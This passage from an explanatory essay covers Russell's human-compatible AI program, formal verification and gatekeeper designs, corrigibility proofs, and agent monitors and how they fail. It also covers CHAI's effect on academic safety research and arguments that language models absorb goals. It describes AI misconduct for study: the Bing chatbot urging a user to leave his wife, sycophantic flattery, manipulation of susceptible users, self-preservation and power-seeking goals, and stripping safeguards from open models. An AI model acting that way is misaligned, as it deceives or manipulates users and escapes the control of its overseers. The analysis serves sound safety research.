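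A **verifier** proves that the machine meets the specification within the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. According to Russell's *Daedalus* essay, such checks are already routine for chip designs. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. People could therefore let an untrusted AI system search for the proof.

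Suppose the dispenser's world model includes a pharmacist who refills it every month and loads the wrong tablets once in 100,000 refills, and that the wrong tablets always poison the patient. That makes about 120 poisonings per million patients a year, so the verifier rejects the design. If the engineers add a sensor that misses one wrong tablet type in a thousand, the figure falls to 0.12 and the design passes. But if they had forgotten to include the pharmacist in the model, the verifier would have approved the first design.

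Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that accounts for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. If *ε* is one in a million, that bound is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million.

Assistance games could supply the specification, which would require the machine to be provably beneficial to the person within the game. Russell's earlier results would then be one part of a larger system. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that using assistance games this way brings back the difficulties of learning preferences from behavior.

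Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed a related plan in their 2023 paper "Provably Safe Systems". They would start with simple sensors, memory and processors whose makers can prove, from physics, that each part meets its specification and reveals tampering. Larger systems would then inherit guarantees from their parts. The plan directly addresses attacks like the one on smart cards, but it works only against the kinds of attack that the physical model includes.

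They would also replace neural networks with ordinary code where possible. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its method as a Python program, and his group then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. He called it a toy example. Addition also has an unusually clear specification.

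### A machine that puts deference first

Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, applied formal proof to corrigibility in 2025. His machine maximizes a weighted sum of five separate scores, in order of priority: waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task.

Suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score ranges from −1 to 1. Acting without approval changes the approval score from 1 to −1, which lowers the machine's total score by 20. The truth, caution and task scores together can raise it by at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19. The machine therefore waits, however valuable the task seems and however often the person errs. The gardening robot, by contrast, stopped waiting for an owner who made too many mistakes.

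A real machine would have to learn these scores, so Nayebi also bounds the damage from errors. Suppose the learned total is never wrong by more than 0.01, imperfect planning lowers the total by at most another 0.01, and any irreversible step lowers the caution score by at least half a point. With the weights above, his formula guarantees that the machine acts without approval, switches itself off unasked, lies or does something irreversible at most 16% of the time. The true rate could be much lower, but a 16% ceiling is weak for such small errors. Larger weights would widen the safety margins but also magnify mistakes in the learned scores.

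Nayebi's abstract describes the errors as mean-squared, a kind of average that developers can estimate from test data. The theorems themselves require a limit on the largest error in any possible situation, which is much harder to establish. A network with a low average error can still be badly wrong when someone tries to switch the system off.

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, since a machine can obey every shutdown command and still do harm. To show that people benefit from his machine, he assumes that the person supervising it switches it off whenever she should expect to do better without it, and that switching it off is not harmful on average. The first assumption is hard to satisfy when the machine knows more than she does.

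His theorem for a long series of decisions has conditions that are even harder to meet than those of the one-step theorem. The safety margins must exceed anything the machine could gain later by misbehaving now, but the weights that widen the margins also increase those later gains. Under the paper's definitions, the condition can hold only for an extremely short-sighted machine, one that values each step at less than a ninth of the one before. The guarantee of benefit also requires that the task be worth, in every safe situation, at least the maximum value of any single step. That is possible only if every safe step is perfect, and the formula then allows no error.

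He also proves that no general method can decide, for every machine and environment, whether the machine will ever misbehave. Someone could build a machine that runs an arbitrary program and does harm only if the program finishes, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can always predict whether a program will finish. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds a related limit on any sound verification system, however much computing power it has.

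Neither result rules out proofs about machines designed to be easy to check. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that people can never make superintelligent AI completely safe, but accepts that they can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Nayebi himself proposes checking behavior over a limited number of steps, which he proves is feasible.

### Can anyone write the model and the specification?

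Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept verification as a tool but doubt that it can prevent the harms people fear most. Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesizer that comes with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. He argues that engineers would have to simulate a new virus and the human body over years to predict what the virus does to a person. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He adds that a buyer could not easily confirm that her machine matches the one in the proof and has no hidden wiring or manufacturing defects.

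Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, also says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. He thinks the three-part design only moves the problem, because its builders must still convince him that the world model matches the world. MIRI's theorists and the lab researchers who developed reward modeling had made a similar complaint about assistance games, which they said move the problem into the prior.

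Omohundro answered the objections about DNA and size in a comment on Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He wrote that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and a "gatekeeper" would block all others, and that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to judge which sequences are harmful. The large network would have to supply a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper would check the proof, so nobody would need to verify the network itself.

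Formal proof works well where someone can state what counts as acceptable. If a synthesizer were locked to make only what a board had approved, the proof would cover the lock, but the board's judgment about biology would be as fallible as before. Researchers would also have to wait for the board's approval before making anything new.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to the objection about world models by arguing that a model can be trustworthy without being exact, as long as every claim in it is true. For example, a model whose only claim is that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. An engineer can build safely using such a cautious model, but will reject some designs that would have been fine.

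One reader asked her how anyone would produce such a model of human psychology, which is the hardest case for her reply. If the only safe claim about a persuasive message is that readers might do anything after reading it, a verifier would have to block every message, making the system safe but useless.

Dickson wrote that most proponents of the approach expect guaranteed failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach allows a specification to state an acceptable probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that with theirs, those assumptions are at least written down where regulators can challenge them. That is an advantage, but real-world tests can expose facts that nobody thought to write down.

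### What researchers had built by 2026

Those on Hatfield-Dodds's side wanted a demonstration, and one commenter on Ammann's post called the agenda "vaporware". Another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that funders were already backing projects to test it.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a large program of this kind, the £59 million *Safeguarded AI*, which Dalrymple led. ARIA originally planned to build a gatekeeper AI that would reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had called off the selection of a team for the machine-learning part, which was to use frontier AI to model complicated real-world systems and to train verifiable autonomous ones. ARIA expanded its work on mathematical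 tools instead.

By 2026, ARIA expected to apply the tools first to cybersecurity and microelectronics. Its new thesis, *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, starts from the problem that AI agents now write software much faster than people can verify it. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both favor verifying more software, so ARIA has moved towards work that both sides support. The change leaves the critics without the demonstration they asked for, but it does not show that the original gatekeeper is impossible.

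*AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends proofs that an agent can reach only approved systems. It predicts that AI-written code will make such proofs much easier to produce, but acknowledges that they cannot remove every risk.

Results for language-model agents are mixed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies and finds that when programs translate plain-language requirements into formal ones, the results are usually well formed but often mean the wrong thing. A proof based on a bad translation gives false confidence. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports the same doubt about GPT-5, and notes that speed limits and boundaries on where a robot may go are much easier to specify than the intent behind a new instruction.

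Monitors that check each action as an agent works are the most mature method in the survey and the only one that companies have put into production. They look only one or a few steps ahead. In one study, blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe results. For example, a monitor might let an agent cancel a customer's flight and then block the new booking, leaving the customer without a flight even if each decision was reasonable on its own.

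### One in ten million

Russell increasingly argues in terms of numerical limits on risk. In February 2026, he told an audience in New Delhi that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in ten million a year. Mint (2026) reports that he compared this limit with the 10% to 20% risk of extinction that some AI companies acknowledge and the 60% to 70% that some of their engineers had told him. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

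His figures imply a smaller factor. A 10% risk is one million times the nuclear limit, and 70% is seven million times. The nuclear limit is also per year, while the AI estimates apparently cover all the years to come. A 10% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, or 50,000 times the limit. Engineers also calculate a plant's risk from its design, while the AI figures are personal judgments. His criticism of the industry still holds, because the gap remains enormous and a reactor failure would not kill everyone.

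The proof about the dispenser's code rules out a fifth tablet in every case the model covers, but in no others. A limit on poisonings permits some failures, but it applies to all poisonings, whether a pharmacist, a short circuit or something else caused them.

It is hard to show that a system meets such a limit. If a self-driving car drives a million miles without an accident, its accident rate is probably not much above one per million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of the same record, and engineers would need about three million accident-free miles to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. To confirm the nuclear limit in the same way, they would need about 30 million years of operation without a failure, summed over all plants.

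Engineers calculate very small risks from the failure rates of a system's parts. If two independent safety systems each fail once in a thousand times, both fail once in a million times. But if a flood disables both once in ten thousand times, the true rate is at least a hundred times higher. The calculation depends on a model of what can go wrong, just as a proof does.

Adversaries make it even harder to bound risk statistically. A chatbot that gives dangerous help on one request in a million looks very safe if requests arrive at random, but someone who finds that request can send it every day. A proof that covers all requests would rule out this attack, which is the best argument for seeking proofs. But even a perfect proof relies on a world model that could be wrong, so a developer who promises a risk below one in ten million must be almost that sure of the model.

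A public contest could settle much of this for narrow systems. A team would build a verified gatekeeper for a DNA synthesizer and publish its specification, its world model and a numerical limit on failures. Independent attackers with physical access would then try to make both this machine and a thoroughly tested conventional one produce a forbidden sequence. If the verified machine failed far less often, and only for reasons covered by its published model, Dickson's doubts would be much weaker for machines of this kind. If attackers kept getting in through the hardware or through gaps in the specification, he would be right that the proof covers the easy part.

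For a general assistant, the crucial test is whether anyone can write the specification. One group could write a formal definition of harmful advice, and another could spend the following year collecting cases in which advice hurt people. The share of those cases that the definition covers would measure how much of the problem a proof could apply to. Russell's claim that people are no worse off for having the machine would need a different trial. Researchers would randomly give some households an assistant built on his principles, then compare how well those households say they are doing with what households without one say.

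## How far the program brought safety research into academic computer science

Russell also wanted safety to become an ordinary part of AI research, and by one measure it has. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers at leading AI and AI ethics conferences, counts 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers.

CHAI claimed part of the credit before most of that growth had happened. Russell and the center's staff wrote in *Progress Report* (2020) that CHAI's papers had "helped to establish AI safety as a respectable field within mainstream AI". But other people were working towards the same goal, and the release of ChatGPT later changed the whole field. Judging the claim requires asking how much of the growth would have happened without CHAI.

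### A center that one donor made possible

CHAI would probably not have existed without a grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder with a program on global catastrophic risks. In 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* explains that Russell did not plan to announce such a center without substantial new money, and that no other large funder was in sight. He had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American defense research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of that was already committed.

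Open Philanthropy wanted the center to help build the field of AI safety. It expected the center to make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and perhaps make a career of it, and hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would firmly establish safety as a subject within machine learning. It estimated a 50% chance that after two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

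Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a supplement of $200,000, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five years. It also gave $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that works with CHAI. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists what three donors had given the center by June 2022: just over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, almost $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a little more than $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of that total. Its two main grants average $1.75 million a year, while Russell had thought the center could eventually use about $7 million a year.

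### Professors, students and papers

CHAI started with professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. By 2020 it had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and roughly 25 doctoral students. The faculty list is weak evidence of influence, because most of the founding professors had established their reputations in other areas of AI and could join without changing what they worked on.

The program's former students are better evidence of its reach into academic computer science. According to CHAI's *Our People*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell now teaches at MIT, Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton and Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford. Two former postdoctoral researchers also teach, Erdem Bıyık at the University of Southern California and Karthika Mohan at Oregon State. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) adds Andrea Bajcsy at Carnegie Mellon. Other alumni run research organizations or went to industry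 labs. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Gleave founded FAR.AI, whose London workshop drew more than 200 people (*London Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026).

Hadfield-Menell's appointment is the most telling sign that the program had reached academic computer science. Russell believed Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk about misaligned machines and the new model. Such an appointment commits a department for years to a subject that many academics had avoided.

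It is harder to say what these people would have done without CHAI. Fisac became interested when he took Russell's 2016 course on human-compatible AI, so the influence on him is clear. Rohin Shah was studying programming languages and had already become convinced that safety mattered before he joined CHAI, which gave him somewhere to work on it. Sadigh began her doctorate in 2012, four years before CHAI opened, and came to the center from another Berkeley lab through a collaboration with Anca Dragan.

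CHAI's researchers published 54 papers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021 (Russell, 2022, *CHAI Progress Report*), and its students published 32 in the year to April 2023. They sent most of their work to the most selective general conferences, because Russell wanted the new model to become normal in AI rather than stay within a small safety community. Of the eight papers CHAI lists in the main program of NeurIPS 2020, about five concern learning preferences, assisting people or avoiding side effects, and the others cover more general topics such as planning. One paper that argued directly for assistance games over reward learning appeared at a workshop, where it won a prize.

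The center also ran an annual workshop, which grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it moved online. CHAI invited about 250 people to the tenth workshop (*10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026). Just over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to change their work significantly, but previous participants had recommended most of them, so they were probably receptive to begin with.

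Russell later helped found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first two conferences in Paris, on 6 and 7 February 2025 and from 24 to 26 February 2026. The association gives researchers a professional society and a regular meeting that covers both safety and ethics. Safety research had already entered universities before the association was founded, so the association does not explain how that happened.

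### A correction to the textbook

The program probably reached most students through *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell and Norvig's fourth edition, published in 2020, describes the risks of the standard model, the principles of the proposed replacement and most of the technical work on assistance games. Russell cites a survey in *Nature* that found the textbook to be the most widely adopted of roughly 80,000 in computer science.

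Stuart Russell was correcting an omission in his own textbook. ERR Novaator asked him in an interview whether he regretted not having made safety and ethics part of its foundations by 2010, and he added "or even in 1994", when he and Peter Norvig put together the first edition. He couldn't remember any computer science textbook with a chapter on ethics, and none of his lecturers had mentioned the subject during his doctorate. He said that the field was young, and that its researchers wanted to make useful things and assumed a program confined to a screen could not kill or imprison anyone.

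Russell told ERR that he had also failed to notice the standard model, although the first edition organized all earlier work in AI around it. The model worked for finding a route, winning a game or picking up a cup, and he missed its flaw even though the book contained an example of it, a small robot vacuum cleaner. When asked what a fifth edition would need, he mentioned larger models, post-training, and models that reason before they answer, but he thought these would not change the textbook very much.

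Figures for the book's use don't show how many students read the new material. No one-semester course covers all 1,133 pages, and a lecturer who has taught search and probability from the third edition can keep teaching the same topics. Syllabi that list the assigned chapters would be more informative. The evidence from Berkeley is more direct. Russell and his colleagues taught graduate courses there on human-compatible AI in 2016, the safety of artificial general intelligence in 2018, and the foundations of beneficial AI in 2020. Berkeley's AI admissions committee also noticed that more applicants were mentioning CHAI, although the center's report gives no numbers.

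The strongest case for the program is therefore that it made safety research respectable. Before a doctoral student can write a thesis on safety, she needs a professor willing to supervise it, conference referees who will take it seriously and some prospect of a job afterwards. CHAI supplied supervisors, put papers through peer review and produced graduates whom other universities hired. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, so his raising the subject made it safer for others to do the same. Turing Award winner Judea Pearl wrote that *Human Compatible* had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". Later events may have produced rapid growth in the field only because CHAI had prepared universities for it.

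### What else was changing

Other people and institutions were also bringing safety research into universities, some of them before CHAI existed. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about the long-term risks. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, many at universities. This was a year before CHAI opened, but Russell co-chaired the conference and was among those the institute funded, so he may deserve credit for changes that his center had no part in.

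"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016, two months before CHAI's launch. Its six authors, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described accidents that might happen with ordinary machine-learning systems. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody penalized it, or cover up a mess to avoid seeing it. The paper gave students five research problems that they could start on without believing in superintelligence or assistance games. Its authors included Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, whose later work at industry labs gave academics methods and models to study.

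The labs also became major publishers of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares generative AI research at selected universities and companies from January 2020 to March 2025. The universities published 438 papers on safety and reliability and the companies published 255, but such papers made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI research (20%) than of the universities' (14%). Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* names Google and Microsoft among the biggest publishers of safety papers, and argues that researchers who need the most computing power will have to work for such companies.

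Other academic groups are harder to separate from CHAI. Stanford has its own Center for AI Safety, whose *News & Events* lists annual meetings in 2024 and 2025 and the next scheduled for 5 October 2026. Sadigh was the Stanford center's co-director in 2020, so one could count the center as a rival explanation for the growth of academic safety research or as one of CHAI's results. Her research also drew on formal verification, a field whose researchers had their own long-standing interest in safety.

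The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave students a powerful system whose faults they could examine on an ordinary computer, and it made the risks of AI a subject of daily news. In CHAI's 2023 report, Russell called the release "a turning point." Some of its effect came through his program, since Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organized the widely signed statement of May 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

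### When the growth came

If CHAI and the textbook were the main causes of the rise in safety papers, the number should have risen steadily from about 2017 as students graduated and lecturers changed their courses. A rise caused mainly by ChatGPT should be sudden and start in 2023 or 2024.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used an automated classifier to count safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences.

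| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share | Safety papers relative to previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 2.9 times |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 1.2 times |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 1.5 times |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 2.1 times |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 3.7 times |

The sharpest break is between 2023 and 2024. Submissions to the 2023 conferences closed by May of that year, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, so the 2024 conferences were the first for which most authors could have started a project in response to it. Growth continued after that, and according to the study, 2026 had over 100 times as many safety papers as 2019, which means more than 900, and their share was over 25 times as high, which means about 8% or more.

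Six years after CHAI opened, safety was still only 1% of the papers at these conferences, which weakens the case for crediting the program with most of the growth. Its influence could have been delayed, since a doctorate takes five or six years and a student who read the new textbook as an undergraduate in 2021 might well publish her first safety paper in 2024. But lecturers adopt a new edition gradually, so the textbook is a poor explanation for a number that nearly quadruples in one year.

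CHAI's own papers also made up a much smaller share of safety research as the field grew. If the classifier counted the five relevant NeurIPS papers of 2020 as safety research, they were about a fifth of the 26 safety papers at all three conferences that year. CHAI's students published 32 papers in 2022–23. The same number in 2024 would have been less than 9% of that year's total, even if all of them had been on safety and had appeared at one of the three conferences.

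The growth of AI as a whole explains little of the later rise in safety papers. Conferences have grown, and *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds that ICLR alone accepted about nineteen times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017. But the figures in *Whose Safety?* show almost 1,300 safety papers in 2025, when there would have been only about 100 if safety had kept its 2020 share. AI ethics, a related subject that also benefited from public concern, stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout. Something therefore favored safety in particular, and the availability of language models is a likely cause. The largest topic in the three-conference study is interpretability, which tries to understand what happens inside a trained network, followed by training for alignment and by attacks on models. Assistance games are not among the leading topics.

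Earlier turning points are harder to interpret. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, finds that growth has increased since 2016 and assumes that the spread of deep learning is part of the reason. CHAI launched and "Concrete Problems" appeared that same year. But *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that publication sped up after 2015 in all five AI subfields it examined, so an upturn in safety at about that time needs no special explanation.

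*Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, estimates that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety came out between 2018 and 2023. The annual number grew by 312%, but safety was still only about 2% of all AI research. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that researchers have no accepted standard for what belongs in the field, so ETO had to write its own definition. A wide definition includes work by engineers who make image classifiers more reliable and have never heard of Russell's program.

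Growth by country is another rough check on the program's influence. According to ETO's *AI safety*, American researchers produced the most articles between 2019 and 2024, with 11,829, but their annual output rose by 66%, compared with 139% in Germany and 365% in China. The United States started from a higher base, and ideas from Berkeley can spread abroad, but a center there is unlikely to be the main cause of much faster growth in other countries.

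### Did the money narrow the field?

Some critics accept that donors helped build the field but object to its priorities. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, argued in *Wired* in 2022 that wealthy supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, were directing talent and money towards preventing speculative catastrophes. In her view, this came at the expense of people whom AI systems already harm.

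The funders' statements partly support her. Open Philanthropy said it chose Russell because he seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI, "particularly the specific risks we are most focused on", than any comparably senior academic that it knew of. CHAI's 2020 report lists "values-based community building" as a goal, meaning connecting researchers who were beginning to share its moral concerns about existential and societal-scale risks. A workshop that relies on past participants to recommend new ones is likely to attract people who already agree.

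*Whose Safety?* found 30 papers focused on race among 3,307 on safety or ethics at the four machine-learning conferences that publish most safety research. Research on racial harm grew only as fast as ethics research did and remained mostly at three specialist ethics conferences, where just 63 safety papers appeared in six years. Safety researchers and people who study racial harm therefore rarely publish in the same places.

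The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period and their share of the total held steady, so safety did not grow by displacing ethics. CHAI has also worked on present harms, especially those of recommender systems, and one of its scientists co-wrote a brief to the US Supreme Court about them.

This reply is convincing about the total amount of ethics research but less convincing about who gets attention. Mainstream conferences in 2025 had 1,255 papers on safety and 836 on ethics. A donor can also influence a field through the few people who train its students and define its problems, without paying for most of its papers. Still, ethics researchers had built their own conferences before safety grew, so the separation between the two groups is not evidence that donors caused it. Comparing applicants who narrowly won safety grants with those who narrowly missed them would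 be more informative. If the winners moved away from research on discrimination and the others did not, Gebru's charge would be well founded.

### Finding out what the program caused

Careers show that universities wanted to hire people CHAI trained, but ambitious students choose strong centers, and some would have worked on safety anyway. A citation shows that an author knew a paper, or at least thought she should mention it. Citation counts leave out students who learned an idea from a lecture and include papers that cite the off-switch game only to dismiss it. Syllabi record what lecturers planned to teach, but not whether the teaching changed anyone's plans. Counts of papers show when a field grew, which can make an explanation with the wrong timing less likely, but they cannot identify the cause when several things happened at once.

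Researchers could better estimate whether CHAI's graduates drew colleagues into safety research by comparing departments that hired one with similar departments whose offer to one was declined. They would count safety papers by the other professors and their students for several years before and after the offer. If safety research grew more in the departments that hired a graduate, and the difference appeared before 2023, the graduates were bringing colleagues into the field. If output in both groups stayed flat until 2023 and then rose equally, the graduates had little effect on their colleagues, and language models would better explain the growth.

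A survey could capture influence that doesn't show up in hiring. It could ask a random sample of people who wrote their first safety paper between 2017 and 2026 what they had read, whom they had worked with and why they started. Because memory is unreliable, their answers should be checked against dated applications and research proposals. Part of the program's claim would still be untested, because nobody can observe how the years after ChatGPT would have gone if the standard textbook had still treated the objective as given and no major university had hired a professor to work on misaligned machines.

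## The proponents' case against large language models, and the replies

Language models made safety research popular, but Russell thinks engineers build them the wrong way. In February 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that training them on vast amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe", and Mint quotes him as adding, "No amount of papering over that problem is really going to fix it." That criticism covers much of the new safety research, including work by people from CHAI.

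### From inserted goals to absorbed ones

In his 2022 *Daedalus* essay, Russell wrote that machines might take control by pursuing fixed objectives, "ones that we ourselves have inserted". He saw no need to imagine machines generating their own objectives.

Russell's position and wording changed after ChatGPT's release. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee that July, he first said that machines' objectives are "of course, provided by us", but later warned that language models "may be forming their own objectives". In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), from December, he said only that people "typically" provide the objectives.

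*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had raised the possibility before him, noting that models trained on persuasive text might pick up the goals behind it. A robot trained to mimic people in videos might try to punch its operators if the videos included boxing matches.

The shift from objectives that designers write to goals that models absorb affects Russell's remedy as well as his diagnosis. A designer can reread a bad objective she wrote, but an absorbed goal was never written down. Russell's three principles also assume that designers can choose a machine's objective. If training on text leaves a machine with goals of its own, an instruction to serve human preferences might be just one more influence on its behavior. This helps explain why Russell wants engineers to build machines differently rather than retrain existing ones.

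### How imitation could instil goals

A language model learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. In his July testimony, Russell described this as learning to imitate people's decisions, since writers choose each word for a reason, such as to sell a product, win an election or persuade someone to marry them. In his 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he used Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to argue that training a system to imitate something with goals is likely to create something like those goals in the system.

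A model trained on an estate agent's letters could memorize that she praises the garden in one and avoids mentioning the damp in another. But if it represents her as wanting to sell the house, it can predict both letters and many that were not in its training data.

Russell expects a model to learn many such goals as separate "modes", much as it learns separate languages, and the conversation determines which one is active. Suppose one conversation in a thousand in the training text is a courtship, and a certain kind of remark is 50 times as common in courtships as elsewhere. After one such remark, the probability that the conversation is a courtship is still under 5%. After two it is about 71%, and a good predictor will start to write like a suitor. Russell's example is the Bing chatbot, which in 2023 told the journalist Kevin Roose at length that it loved him and that he should leave his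 wife. The modes need not be consistent, so the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

In an April 2023 talk, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, Russell argued that "imitation learning is not alignment" because a machine can acquire human goals without sharing our values. He distinguished common goals, such as painting a wall or limiting climate change, from "indexical" goals, which depend on who has them. A robot that learns from its owner to want a wall painted helps her by painting it, but a robot that learns to want coffee and drinks it itself does not. Wanting to rule the world is also an indexical goal, and it becomes more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable.

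In the same talk, Russell called humanity's whole written record useful evidence about human preferences, so he doesn't object to machines reading human text. A machine that treats a love letter as evidence learns that the writer wants to be loved and might help him, but training a machine to continue the letter teaches it to court the reader.

### Why later training does not reassure him

Russell told CNN (2023) that nobody knows whether language models have learned internal goals. In his testimony, he explained that engineers can examine every number in a network but cannot make sense of most of what they find. He therefore claims that such goals are likely and that nobody can rule them out, but not that anyone has found them.

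*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes a partial tool for researchers, a way to estimate how much a training passage raised the probability of an output. One test used an answer written in the role of a superintelligent AI. For a model with 810 million parameters, an influential passage came from a role-playing game and shared phrases with the answer. For a model with 52 billion, an influential passage discussed the risks of superintelligent machines, and its text is recognizably from Russell's 2016 article in *Scientific American*. The larger model may therefore have learned how to write in this role partly from a warning about such machines. That supports Russell's view that models absorb patterns of motive from text, although the passage was about AI rather than somebody's personal ambition. The method also traces only words, and cannot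 establish that the model has a goal when it produces them.

Training with human feedback adds a different fault. ERR Novaator, in its November 2026 interview with Russell, summarizes him as saying that developers train chatbots to please users, so chatbots inherently favor flattery over truth and give the answers people expect, even false ones. This sycophancy fits his older argument better than his newer one, because developers themselves gave the models the objective of winning approval. In simulations published in 2024, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley found that training on users' approval could teach a model to manipulate the most susceptible users.

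Russell sees some value in this later training. He told ERR that it was exciting work that broadly aimed to make a system act in people's interests, but that it lacked a detailed theory. In 2023 he granted that it made harmful answers less frequent, but he called the methods "highly porous" and compared them to a nuclear plant that leaks continuously and often explodes. In his December statement he added that anyone can easily remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, and cited research that did so. This shows that harmful abilities survive safety training, but not that the model had harmful goals, because the intent came from the people who removed the safeguards.

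### What he asks for instead

In his 2024 talk, Russell called "making AI safe" a conceptual trap, because it treats AI systems as if they had arrived on an alien spaceship and people had to tame them. He wants engineers to make machines that are safe by construction. He still prefers a machine that remains uncertain about its objective and acts for people. According to ERR, he thinks this design would also cure sycophancy. He also supports "well-founded" systems, built from parts that engineers understand, and "formal oracles", which only choose the next valid step in a proof.

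Bengio and his colleagues largely agree with this criticism. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argue that a model trained on human text would absorb malicious behavior and the full range of human goals, including self-preservation and the pursuit of power. They propose a Scientist AI that would learn to explain what people write instead of continuing it. Given a letter that says "I love you", it would estimate the probabilities that the writer is in love, that he wants money, and that he is a character in a novel, then weight these explanations accordingly when answering questions. Since it is supposed to have no goals of its own, it is closer to Russell's formal oracles than to his assistance games. But people want AI to do things for them, and a company could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would work best and then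 taking that action.

The other half of Russell's proposal is legal. In his July testimony he wanted developers to show that a system meets safety criteria before they sell it, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote. He admitted that nobody could yet write a criterion that would ban exactly the systems that threaten humanity, so he proposed "red lines", clearly unacceptable behaviors that a developer should have to prove its system will not show. Examples include a system copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers and helping terrorists make biological weapons. Meeting this requirement would be necessary for release but would not prove a system safe. He also suggested computers that run a program only if it comes with a proof of safety that the hardware has checked.

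Russell applied the same standard to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, just after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed pacing the development of the most advanced systems. Russell told NDTV that only slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a "barrier across the track" that a system could pass only after its developer had demonstrated the necessary safety properties, and he thought Amodei's essay was really asking for this too. InternetUA's report on his interview the following month presents him as a critic of Anthropic's proposal who wants mandatory state certification instead. The disagreement may be smaller than that report implies, since Russell and Amodei both want outside checks.

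In Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell reports that the White House was quietly starting to discuss something similar with the labs, a system like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States.

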